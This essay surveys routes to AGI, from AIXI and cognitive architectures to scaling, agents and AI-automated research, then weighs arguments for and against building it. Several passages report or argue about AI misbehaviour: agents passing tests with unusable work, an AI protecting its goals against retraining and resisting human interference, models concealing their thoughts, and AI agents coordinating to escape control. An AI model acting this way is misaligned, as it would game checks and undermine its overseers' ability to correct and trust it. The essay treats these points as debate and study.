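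AIXItl is less practical than this suggests. The number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is very short for a program. AIXItl also needs far more time than the *t* steps it allows each program, so the agents it outperforms use far less computation than it does.

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a version that could run. It uses a restricted family of patterns instead of all programs, and samples possible futures at random instead of working through all of them. Without knowing the rules in advance, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. This shows that the theory can guide a working learner, but only in small environments.

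### How far the goal fixes the path

Wang's introduction, updated in February 2026, classifies thirteen projects by the aspect of the mind they aim to reproduce and by their strategy:

| Strategy | Structure | Behavior | Capability | Function | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | HTM | ChatGPT | Cyc | SNePS | NARS, AIXI, AERA |
| Integrated | – | ACT-R, LIDA, MicroPsi | – | Soar, Sigma, OpenCog | – |
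| Hybrid | – | – | – | – | – |

All three projects based on principles are unified, and three of the four based on functions are integrated. A plausible reason is that someone who thinks intelligence follows from one principle will look for one technique that realizes it, while someone who sees intelligence as a collection of functions will want a place for each.

The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that the goal determines the path. ChatGPT is on a different path from the other three projects that aim at humanlike behavior. Capability and structure have only one project each, which is too few to show a pattern. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) also found that the two architectures have similar structures, although ACT-R's developers mainly want to model human behavior in psychological experiments and Soar's want capable agents. The architectures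 are similar enough that Laird and others used them to describe a "Common Model of Cognition".

Wang acknowledges that projects in the same cell can also differ greatly. AIXI assumes unlimited computation, while NARS assumes there is never enough. AERA starts from a small "seed" of code and builds many small models of cause and effect. A project's goal therefore seems to narrow its choice of strategy but not determine its technique.

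The empty hybrid row is harder to interpret. It might mean that joining ready-made parts doesn't work, as Pennachin and Goertzel thought. But Wang lists only active projects that aim clearly at AGI and have published many technical details, so companies that combine techniques for practical purposes don't qualify. ACT-R and Sigma are self-described hybrids, but in the sense that each mixes symbols with numerical methods inside one architecture.

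### Comparison with trained models

Trained models now far outperform all these architectures on almost any test. The closest comparison is in learning unfamiliar games. Rosie needs a teacher to explain the goal and the legal moves, whereas GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out both by itself. AERA's developers say that their agents excel at handling novelty, unlike contemporary AI systems, but that contrast has become difficult to defend.

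Chollet's standard rewards learning from little experience, which may favor Rosie because it can learn a task from a single lesson. But the standard also takes into account what a system knew beforehand, and Laird says Rosie depends on a good deal of built-in knowledge. Trained models have also had far more money and computing power, so their lead doesn't prove that the architectures are wrong. Still, anyone who favors an architecture has to explain why more resources would fix the weaknesses its own developers report.

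Work on the architectures continues. Soar's *Publications* for 2025 and 2026 include studies of drone teams, underwater navigation, factory assistants and lane changes by self-driving cars. They also include methods for translating Soar models into a form that software can check mathematically. NARS researchers held a workshop in Iceland in August 2025. Wang wrote that year that development focused on how the system controls its reasoning and on its inputs and outputs, and that practical applications were still "under consideration".

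Researchers continue on these routes for different reasons. Hyperon's developers expect LLMs to fall short of AGI, though they could be wrong. Laird wants to find what is missing from an account of the mind that already covers a lot. Wang wants a single theory that explains reasoning, learning and planning together. A trained model that did all three would not provide that theory. Better test scores don't matter to him, because NARS already does a little of what his definition requires. Someone who wants a machine that can do most paid work has much less reason to choose these routes, but parts of them may still be used in other systems. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) proposes using models of human thinking as plans for arranging the steps an LLM carries out.

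## The route through large trained models

Frontier AI companies train a very large neural network to predict text, reward it for solving problems, give it tools, and increasingly use it to help build its successor. They don't start from a theory of the mind. People who favor this route expect general intelligence to come out of the training, even if nobody can explain how each ability arises.

### Prediction and scale

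The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, it takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage is "Paris is the capital of" and the next word is "France", the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make "France" more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. After trillions of predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, since all of them help it predict.

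In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how the error falls as models and datasets grow. They fitted the results with the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where L is the average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

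DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives an error of about 1.99. DeepMind then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives an error of about 1.94. This raises the typical probability assigned to the correct token from 13.6 to 14.4 percent. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of the team's tests, showing that companies had been building models that were too big for their data.

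The formula also shows why gains from scale require so much computation. Halving the second term requires a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the third requires almost twelve times as much data. Doing both takes about 90 times as much computation.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the Chinchilla data from a graph and found that the published constants fitted them badly, although a corrected formula of the same form led to similar advice. Companies also depart from that advice on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times as many per parameter as Chinchilla had. Pretraining is also now only the first stage of training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* describes how OpenAI built a series of reasoning models, which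 work through a problem at length before answering, on top of the older GPT-4o.

Sarma and colleagues consider the regularity of scaling one of the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value. But the scaling formula estimates how well a model will predict text, and nobody has an equally reliable formula for when a model will be able to run a laboratory or manage a project.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

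A pretrained network only continues text, and it may continue a question with another question. Companies therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. In mathematics and programming they can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers. A common version has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times and writes out its reasoning.
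2. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning in above-average attempts more probable and the rest less probable.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be hard, but the model must be able to solve them sometimes. Because the program rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer, the model can find methods that no person showed it.

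The method is only as good as the check. An early example comes from *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of a set of real programming tasks. METR's staff read a sample of its work and found none of it fit to use as it stood. That model is long out of date, but the difficulty isn't specific to it. A program can check a sum or a proof much more easily than it can check whether a research idea is worth a year of someone's time.

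### Agents that work for hours

An agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search or a piece of code to run. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. This continues until the model writes that the task is finished.

LeCun has argued that errors pile up in systems that produce one step after another. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step gets through 100 steps 37 percent of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the agent never notices a mistake and can't go back. An agent that runs its code and gets an error message can notice the mistake and go back to fix it. Claude could not have written its 17 million lines of proof for the Riemann hypothesis if every mistake had been final.

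*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also from METR, introduced the "50% time horizon" to track this ability. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach a 40-hour working week in late 2027. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research needs were also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is the cost of inventing tasks that last for days and paying experts to attempt them.

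### AI that helps to build AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group whose members soon found that they meant different things by the phrase. If the phrase covers any process in which AI speeds up some steps and people do the rest, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Under a stricter definition, AI does everything except obtain hardware and approve each stage.

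Conitzer also tried a small experiment. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tested several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that had made it, as he expected, because an ordinary user gets little computing power. The experiment shows that agents can carry out the steps of building a model, but not that they can think of radically better ones. Conitzer points out, however, that an agent inside a company has far more computing power, so a few important improvements to the algorithms might be enough for it to train a model stronger than itself.

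The process would accelerate only if research speed grew faster than the difficulty of each further improvement. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. The waits are then 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and they add up to less than 36 months however many generations follow. If each generation is also twice as hard to improve on as the one before, the waits become 12, 16 and 21 months, and progress slows. Even in the fast case, the waits can't fall below three months if a training run always takes that long.

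Supporters' boldest argument for this route is that even if large trained models lack something AGI needs, they could help to find it if they become good enough at research. Supporters also point out that the same recipe has kept producing new abilities, from translation to research mathematics, without a separate theory for each. Many researchers are unconvinced. In a survey by the AI society AAAI, 76 percent doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

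### Learning on the job

The parameters of an LLM normally stay fixed after its release. What it learns from a user lasts only as long as the conversation, unless software saves notes for later. A new employee, by contrast, retains what they learn and builds on it over time. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning in this way without losing old skills, and critics see its absence as the clearest gap in current models.

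A long trial in one job would be good evidence on whether notes can substitute for changing an agent's parameters. The agent could work in an office for six months, with no limits on its notes, while its developer left its parameters unchanged. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while new human colleagues kept improving, the critics would have a strong case. If it kept pace with them, notes would be an adequate substitute.

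In 2026, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, so stored text can help a great deal within one task. But learning the rules of a small puzzle is much easier than learning how a hospital works. Notes are also better suited to facts than to skills such as playing the violin.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun's alternative is a network that learns how the world behaves, mainly from video. He has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have taken in from text. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, turns each scene into a compact summary and then predicts the next summary. This avoids wasting computation on predicting every pixel of the next frame, including details such as moving leaves. A robot can use such a model to plan by predicting where each of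 several actions would lead and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal.

There is some evidence that the design works. In 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model could then plan how robot arms should pick up and put down objects in two laboratories it had no data from. That is impressive for so little training on robot data, though moving objects around a table is still a narrow skill.

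The fairest test would give an LLM-based system and one of LeCun's the same unfamiliar robot and the same few hours of practice. A large and lasting advantage for his system would support his view. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 already count against any claim that language models can't work out how a new environment behaves or plan within it. They are weaker evidence of how such models would cope in kitchens and on building sites, where objects bend, spill and break. Even if LeCun is right that video is important, researchers may not need to abandon LLMs, because a company can train one network on text, video and robot movements together.

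### Rules and symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are poor at learning rules that hold for every case. In an experiment from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. People who see a few such examples usually conclude the rule is "copy the input", whatever the digits. Marcus recommends neuro-symbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit symbols and rules.

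If a system has learned a rule, it should do as well on large problems as on small ones. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, takes 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten, but the same short procedure solves both. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones. Critics replied that some of the larger versions needed longer answers than the models could give.

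Agents in 2026 can avoid the difficulty by writing a program for the puzzle and running it. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was similar, since Lean checked every line Claude wrote against exact rules. Marcus could fairly call this a neuro-symbolic system. The companies could reply, just as fairly, that a neural network learned to use symbolic tools in training and that nobody had to build the rules into it. They disagree about where the rules should be, but someone who cares only about getting correct proofs has little reason to take a side.

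### How much AI research AI already does

Companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic did so in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

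| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share of delegated research tasks that agents finished unaided, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| METR | Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

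OpenAI had explained how it judges success in an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier examined agents' work, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. In that first analysis, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

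The November estimates count only tasks that agents completed without help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

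*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that researchers also changed what they delegated, which could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, if agents always succeed at 70 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, the overall rate rises from 25 to 45 percent when easy tasks grow from a tenth of the total to half. OpenAI's September post gives some reason to think the agents did improve, because researchers were delegating more complex work over time. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks.

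Anthropic instead measured how much Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then rated it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26 percent in the title is the share of work that Claude "led". This is the second-highest level, at which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. No part of the work reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it. The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own involvement. Having engineers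 rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how much this matters.

METR's figure is closer to what people want to know because it measures progress instead of activity. It compares the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 with the growth over the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI added about 0.7 times the old rate of progress and other causes, such as more computing power, added the remaining 0.2. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

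When individuals work faster, the whole process doesn't speed up by the same amount. If programming takes up 60 percent of a project and becomes ten times faster, the project becomes about 2.2 times faster, because the other 40 percent takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Checking is also a burden in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others on the same day.

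Experts disagree about how large the discount should be. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this is far too pessimistic, and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. The gap between these estimates matters more for forecasts than the difference between 23 and 46 percent. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence can't establish where automated research is heading, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

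### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this route for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). They held the 40-to-60-minute interviews in August and September 2025, before most of the measurements above. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

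Seventeen interviewees described much the same path, in which tools first make programmers faster, agents then take over parts of the research while people set its direction, and finally agents run whole research projects. The companies' 2026 figures fit the middle stage. Computing power was the constraint mentioned most often, in eleven interviews, while five people mentioned data.

Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that it is difficult to train a model to produce a groundbreaking idea because nobody can reliably recognize one in advance. Two others thought the hard part was judgment, since AI can easily generate many ideas but has to discard the bad ones.

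A year later, this distinction only partly holds. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' research judgment and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

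Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Company researchers said that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said people who raise the subject risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics replied that companies need to impress investors, and company researchers noted that firm believers tend to leave universities for industry.

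We can't tell who is right from these explanations of why people hold their views. The milestones the researchers proposed are more useful. One professor would have been impressed by 10,000 lines of error-free AI-written code, enough to start rewriting PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 1,700 times as long, but it isn't quite the same achievement, because Lean automatically rejects every faulty step and most of PyTorch has no comparable checker. Still, doubts about whether AI can carry out long technical work look much weaker than they did in 2025, though it remains reasonable to doubt its ideas.

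Twenty of the 25 participants placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on releases, half expected companies to reserve models that can do such research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants disagreed about fixed limits on self-improvement, but almost all favored more transparency. The sample was not random, and only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part. People with strong views may have been more willing to talk. One author identified the themes, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The division between companies and universities is therefore better evidence of how some people in each place think than of how common each view is.

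### Likeliest to reach which goal

Fletcher and Khan observe that the path to AGI may depend on whether a machine has to match people or exceed them, and on whether it has to do so at all tasks, most or only some. If AGI means doing most work that people do at a computer, large trained models have no serious rival at present. The definition in OpenAI's charter also covers physical work. Under that definition, this route would have to include capable robots, and LeCun's objection would matter much more.

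Under Chollet's definition, the relevant evidence is how little practice the model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. Hassabis's standard requires original theories, so the doubts about research ideas matter most there.

A model that never learns from its work doesn't satisfy Wang's definition, however many professions it masters, while NARS already does to a modest degree. Someone who accepts this definition can therefore prefer NARS and still expect trained models to do most paid work.

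## Arguments for and against building AGI

Arguments about whether to build AGI usually concern machines that could do most human work, and the superintelligence such machines might help create. Hardly anyone objects to NARS, although it meets Wang's definition to a modest degree.

### Health, science and wealth

Supporters of AGI point out that the world has too few scientists to study every disease and too few doctors to treat every patient. If machines could do such work cheaply, people would be healthier and richer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that AI will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, as Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead!* In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines treatments that regrow the lost neurons of Alzheimer's patients and restore old people to youthful health.

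But narrow systems might provide many of these benefits. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps biologists even though it can't do anyone's job. AGI companies also don't seem to prioritize medicine much. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that frontier companies other than Google earn their money from coding and so assign few people to medicine. He said some have at most one person working on it (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

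Supporters can reply that a narrow tool speeds up only one step of research, while people still have to choose the question, plan the experiments and interpret the results. That is true, but some of those other steps are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The medical case for AGI, as opposed to better tools, is strongest if the main obstacle to medical progress is a shortage of good thinking.

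### The cost of delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient who will die of severe heart disease without an operation, and building superintelligence to the operation, which might also kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

His simplest argument has four steps:

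1. Without superintelligence, people alive today will live for another 40 years on average.
2. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years.
3. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once.
4. So launching now increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that it goes wrong.

The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent, but this threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 percent. Even with the full 1,400 years, the threshold would be about 44 percent if people cared 3 percent less about each successive year, which is Bostrom's medium rate in later versions of the model. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double the time they have left,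 and he finds that this kind of caution makes longer delays worthwhile.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if everyone died, and most of what people want apart from their own long and happy lives. He suspects that the average person would think it absurd to be asked whether a chance to live to 1,000 is worth even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

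Bostrom states clearly that he considers only the interests of people alive today. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the best date all things considered also depends on other important factors. This is a fair defense of the paper, but it means the 97 percent threshold can't justify a decision to build.

### If others will build it anyway

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, a paper for the AGI Society's 2026 conference, gives a different reason to build:

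1. Organizations with a lot of money and doubtful aims are already trying to build AGI.
2. In the current political climate, they will go on doing so more or less unhindered.
3. People with better aims could build AGI systems that act as a counterbalance.
4. So people with better aims shouldn't hold back too much.

Almost every developer can use this argument, because almost every developer thinks its own aims are better than its rivals'. If they all act on it, they all hurry and have less time to be careful. Van Belle mentions the American physicists who worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. But Germany never came close, and the American project continued after its leaders had good evidence of this.

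A defender can answer that one company achieves little by stopping alone, and Bostrom warns that a pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. The argument is therefore fairly strong for a single company deciding whether to quit. It is much weaker as an objection to an agreement that would also bind the company's rivals, because the second premise would be false if governments could enforce such an agreement.

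### Wang's case for speeding up

Wang thinks people must educate an AGI like a child, and in his IIIM essay he makes the related claim that intelligence itself is morally neutral. He argues that a system's intelligence comes mainly from its design, while its goals and beliefs come mainly from its experience. Designers can supply some initial rules, similar to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but he thinks these won't resolve every moral issue. In his online introduction, Wang concludes that AGI research should speed up because many crucial safety problems are still open and people will solve them through research.

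Many safety researchers also think that intelligence is morally neutral, which worries them because a very intelligent machine could then have terrible goals. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with Wang by letter. He wanted researchers to slow down work on AI's capabilities and speed up work on safety. Wang replied that nobody had strong enough evidence to ask others to slow down, and that greater safety could come only from "more research on all related topics". Muehlhauser asked whether the same was true of research into making bird flu deadlier.

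Muehlhauser also doubted that education would keep working. An advanced AI has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A machine whose only goal was to finish a video game quickly would have a reason to avoid lessons that gave it other interests. Wang thinks a system's goals are less stable, since the goals it derives along the way may drift from the original ones. That would leave more room for education, but good lessons might not last.

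One of Wang's objections was that researchers could do little about safety until they had simple AGI systems to study. This was a good point in 2012, but it is now a weaker reason for speeding up, because researchers can study today's very capable models without building stronger ones.

### Loss of control and extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In outline, their argument is:

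1. Developers can train an AI to behave well, but they can't choose exactly which goals it ends up with.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering.
3. People couldn't stop a superintelligence.
4. If it didn't care about people, it would use up the resources they need to live.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would die "as a side effect", so the machine wouldn't have to hate anyone. He isn't reassured by how helpful today's chatbots are. He and Yudkowsky compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many surviving children, but their descendants invented contraception. Similarly, an AI that behaves well in training might behave quite differently when it has new options.

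The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can look for bad results and retrain the system, though retraining helps only if they notice the problem while they can still correct it. Amodei goes further and doubts the whole style of argument. In a passage Häggström quotes, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström answers that if Amodei's experience shows where the argument fails, Amodei should explain where. Amodei's point is a good reason not to be nearly certain of extinction, but not a reason to expect pleasant surprises.

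The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power. The two often go together in humans because of how humans evolved, but a machine could have one without the other. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes concern about AI safety from predictions of doom. His 2018 argument counters stories about resentful robots, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal.

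The two authors don't claim complete certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Other people who take the danger seriously give lower odds. According to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

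Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimates it at about 50 percent, though he doesn't claim that the number is precise. Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He argues that people should pause AI development now because researchers still disagree about several of the most basic questions and probably won't settle them until it is too late to change course. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the essay, he thinks an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Companies train for very similar skills, and he finds that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts.

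Unresolved debates don't necessarily imply a 50 percent chance of extinction. Suppose extinction requires an AI to gain the necessary skills, have a motive to use them, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. If each step had a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the probability of extinction would be one in eight. Irving could reply that disaster might happen in several ways, which would raise the total. He could also point out that one in eight is still far more than most people would accept, so his case for a pause doesn't depend on the 50 percent figure.

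Extinction might also come gradually, according to a January 2026 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future. People might let AI systems make more and more decisions because the systems make them better, until people can no longer regain control of their own future. The essay concludes that only an international ban on more powerful AI would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### Power and jobs

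AGI could do great harm even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse to cooperate. A government or company whose machines did all this work would need far fewer people's consent. According to Häggström, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists concentrated power and labor market disruption among the main risks of AI.

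One answer is that several developers would compete, so none could dominate the others. Efforts to slow AI could also concentrate power further. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where it would have less democratic oversight and might make a coup easier. He is right that a badly designed pause could concentrate power, but competition among a few owners protects them from each other more than it protects everyone else.

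Optimists about unemployment point out that earlier machines destroyed many jobs but also led to new ones. This precedent is less reassuring for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because such a machine would outperform people at most of the new jobs too. A better answer is that people need an income more than they need a job, and a much richer society could provide one by taxing the owners of the machines and paying everyone else. However, governments would have to keep doing this when workers could no longer pressure them by striking. Mass unemployment is therefore much more dangerous if AGI also concentrates power.

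### A goal that may serve only a few

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think AGI is the wrong goal. One of the two largely separate arguments in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle* is historical. According to this argument, the project of building AGI grew out of a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose ideas Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the prejudices of eugenics survive among people who want to build AGI, and that talk of benefiting humanity helps those people avoid accountability.

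The other argument is that engineers cannot test AGI. To test a system, they need to know what it should do and under what conditions, but AGI is undefined and supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks instead.

One reply to the historical argument is that an idea with bad origins can still be good. The history is also incomplete, since McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues wanted to build thinking machines before most of these movements had names. Still, the goal's origins are a reason to check whose interests it serves. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly complains that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

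The engineering argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on this history. Developers can reply that they test general systems on large numbers of tasks, much as medical schools examine doctors who will later face cases nobody anticipated. But medical examiners know from long experience how people who pass usually behave afterward, and developers have no such experience with a new kind of mind.

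Some critics are also suspicious of the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed. The companies do benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful, but that motive can't explain the warnings from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the industry's main activity.

### The minds that developers might create

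Building AGI could harm the AGI itself as well as people. If it were conscious, it could suffer, and a company could run a million copies of it. Van Belle raises the possibility that developers are creating AI systems that suffer continuously and couldn't end their suffering if people prevented them from changing their own motives.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) discusses two proposals for avoiding this. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people have a duty not to build machines to which they would have moral obligations, because caring for the machines would take resources away from people.

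Intelligence and consciousness are different things, so an AGI might feel nothing. In that case neither proposal would rule it out. But no one can reliably tell which machines are conscious, so developers couldn't easily show that theirs was exempt.

A conscious AGI might also enjoy its existence. People have children knowing that every child will sometimes suffer, and few think this is wrong. Klotz accepts the comparison with parents and concludes that people who create a mind owe it real concern for its well-being and have to ask whether existing would be good for it. Parents can answer with some confidence because most people are glad to be alive, but nobody has comparable evidence about machines.

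### General intelligence as a danger to its owners

Klotz mainly argues that general intelligence may be bad for a species in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate a varied diet and lived in burrows or water, and biologists have not found that intelligence helped.

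Humans have invented several ways to destroy themselves, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Klotz thinks this is because general intelligence increases a species' power to change the world faster than its ability to foresee the results. If so, even an AGI with excellent values would have the same defect.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs isn't quite fair, because they are a group of related species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. A more important objection, which Klotz calls the most compelling reply to his argument, is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He answers that no species has yet prevented its own extinction this way, and that people have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to control them.

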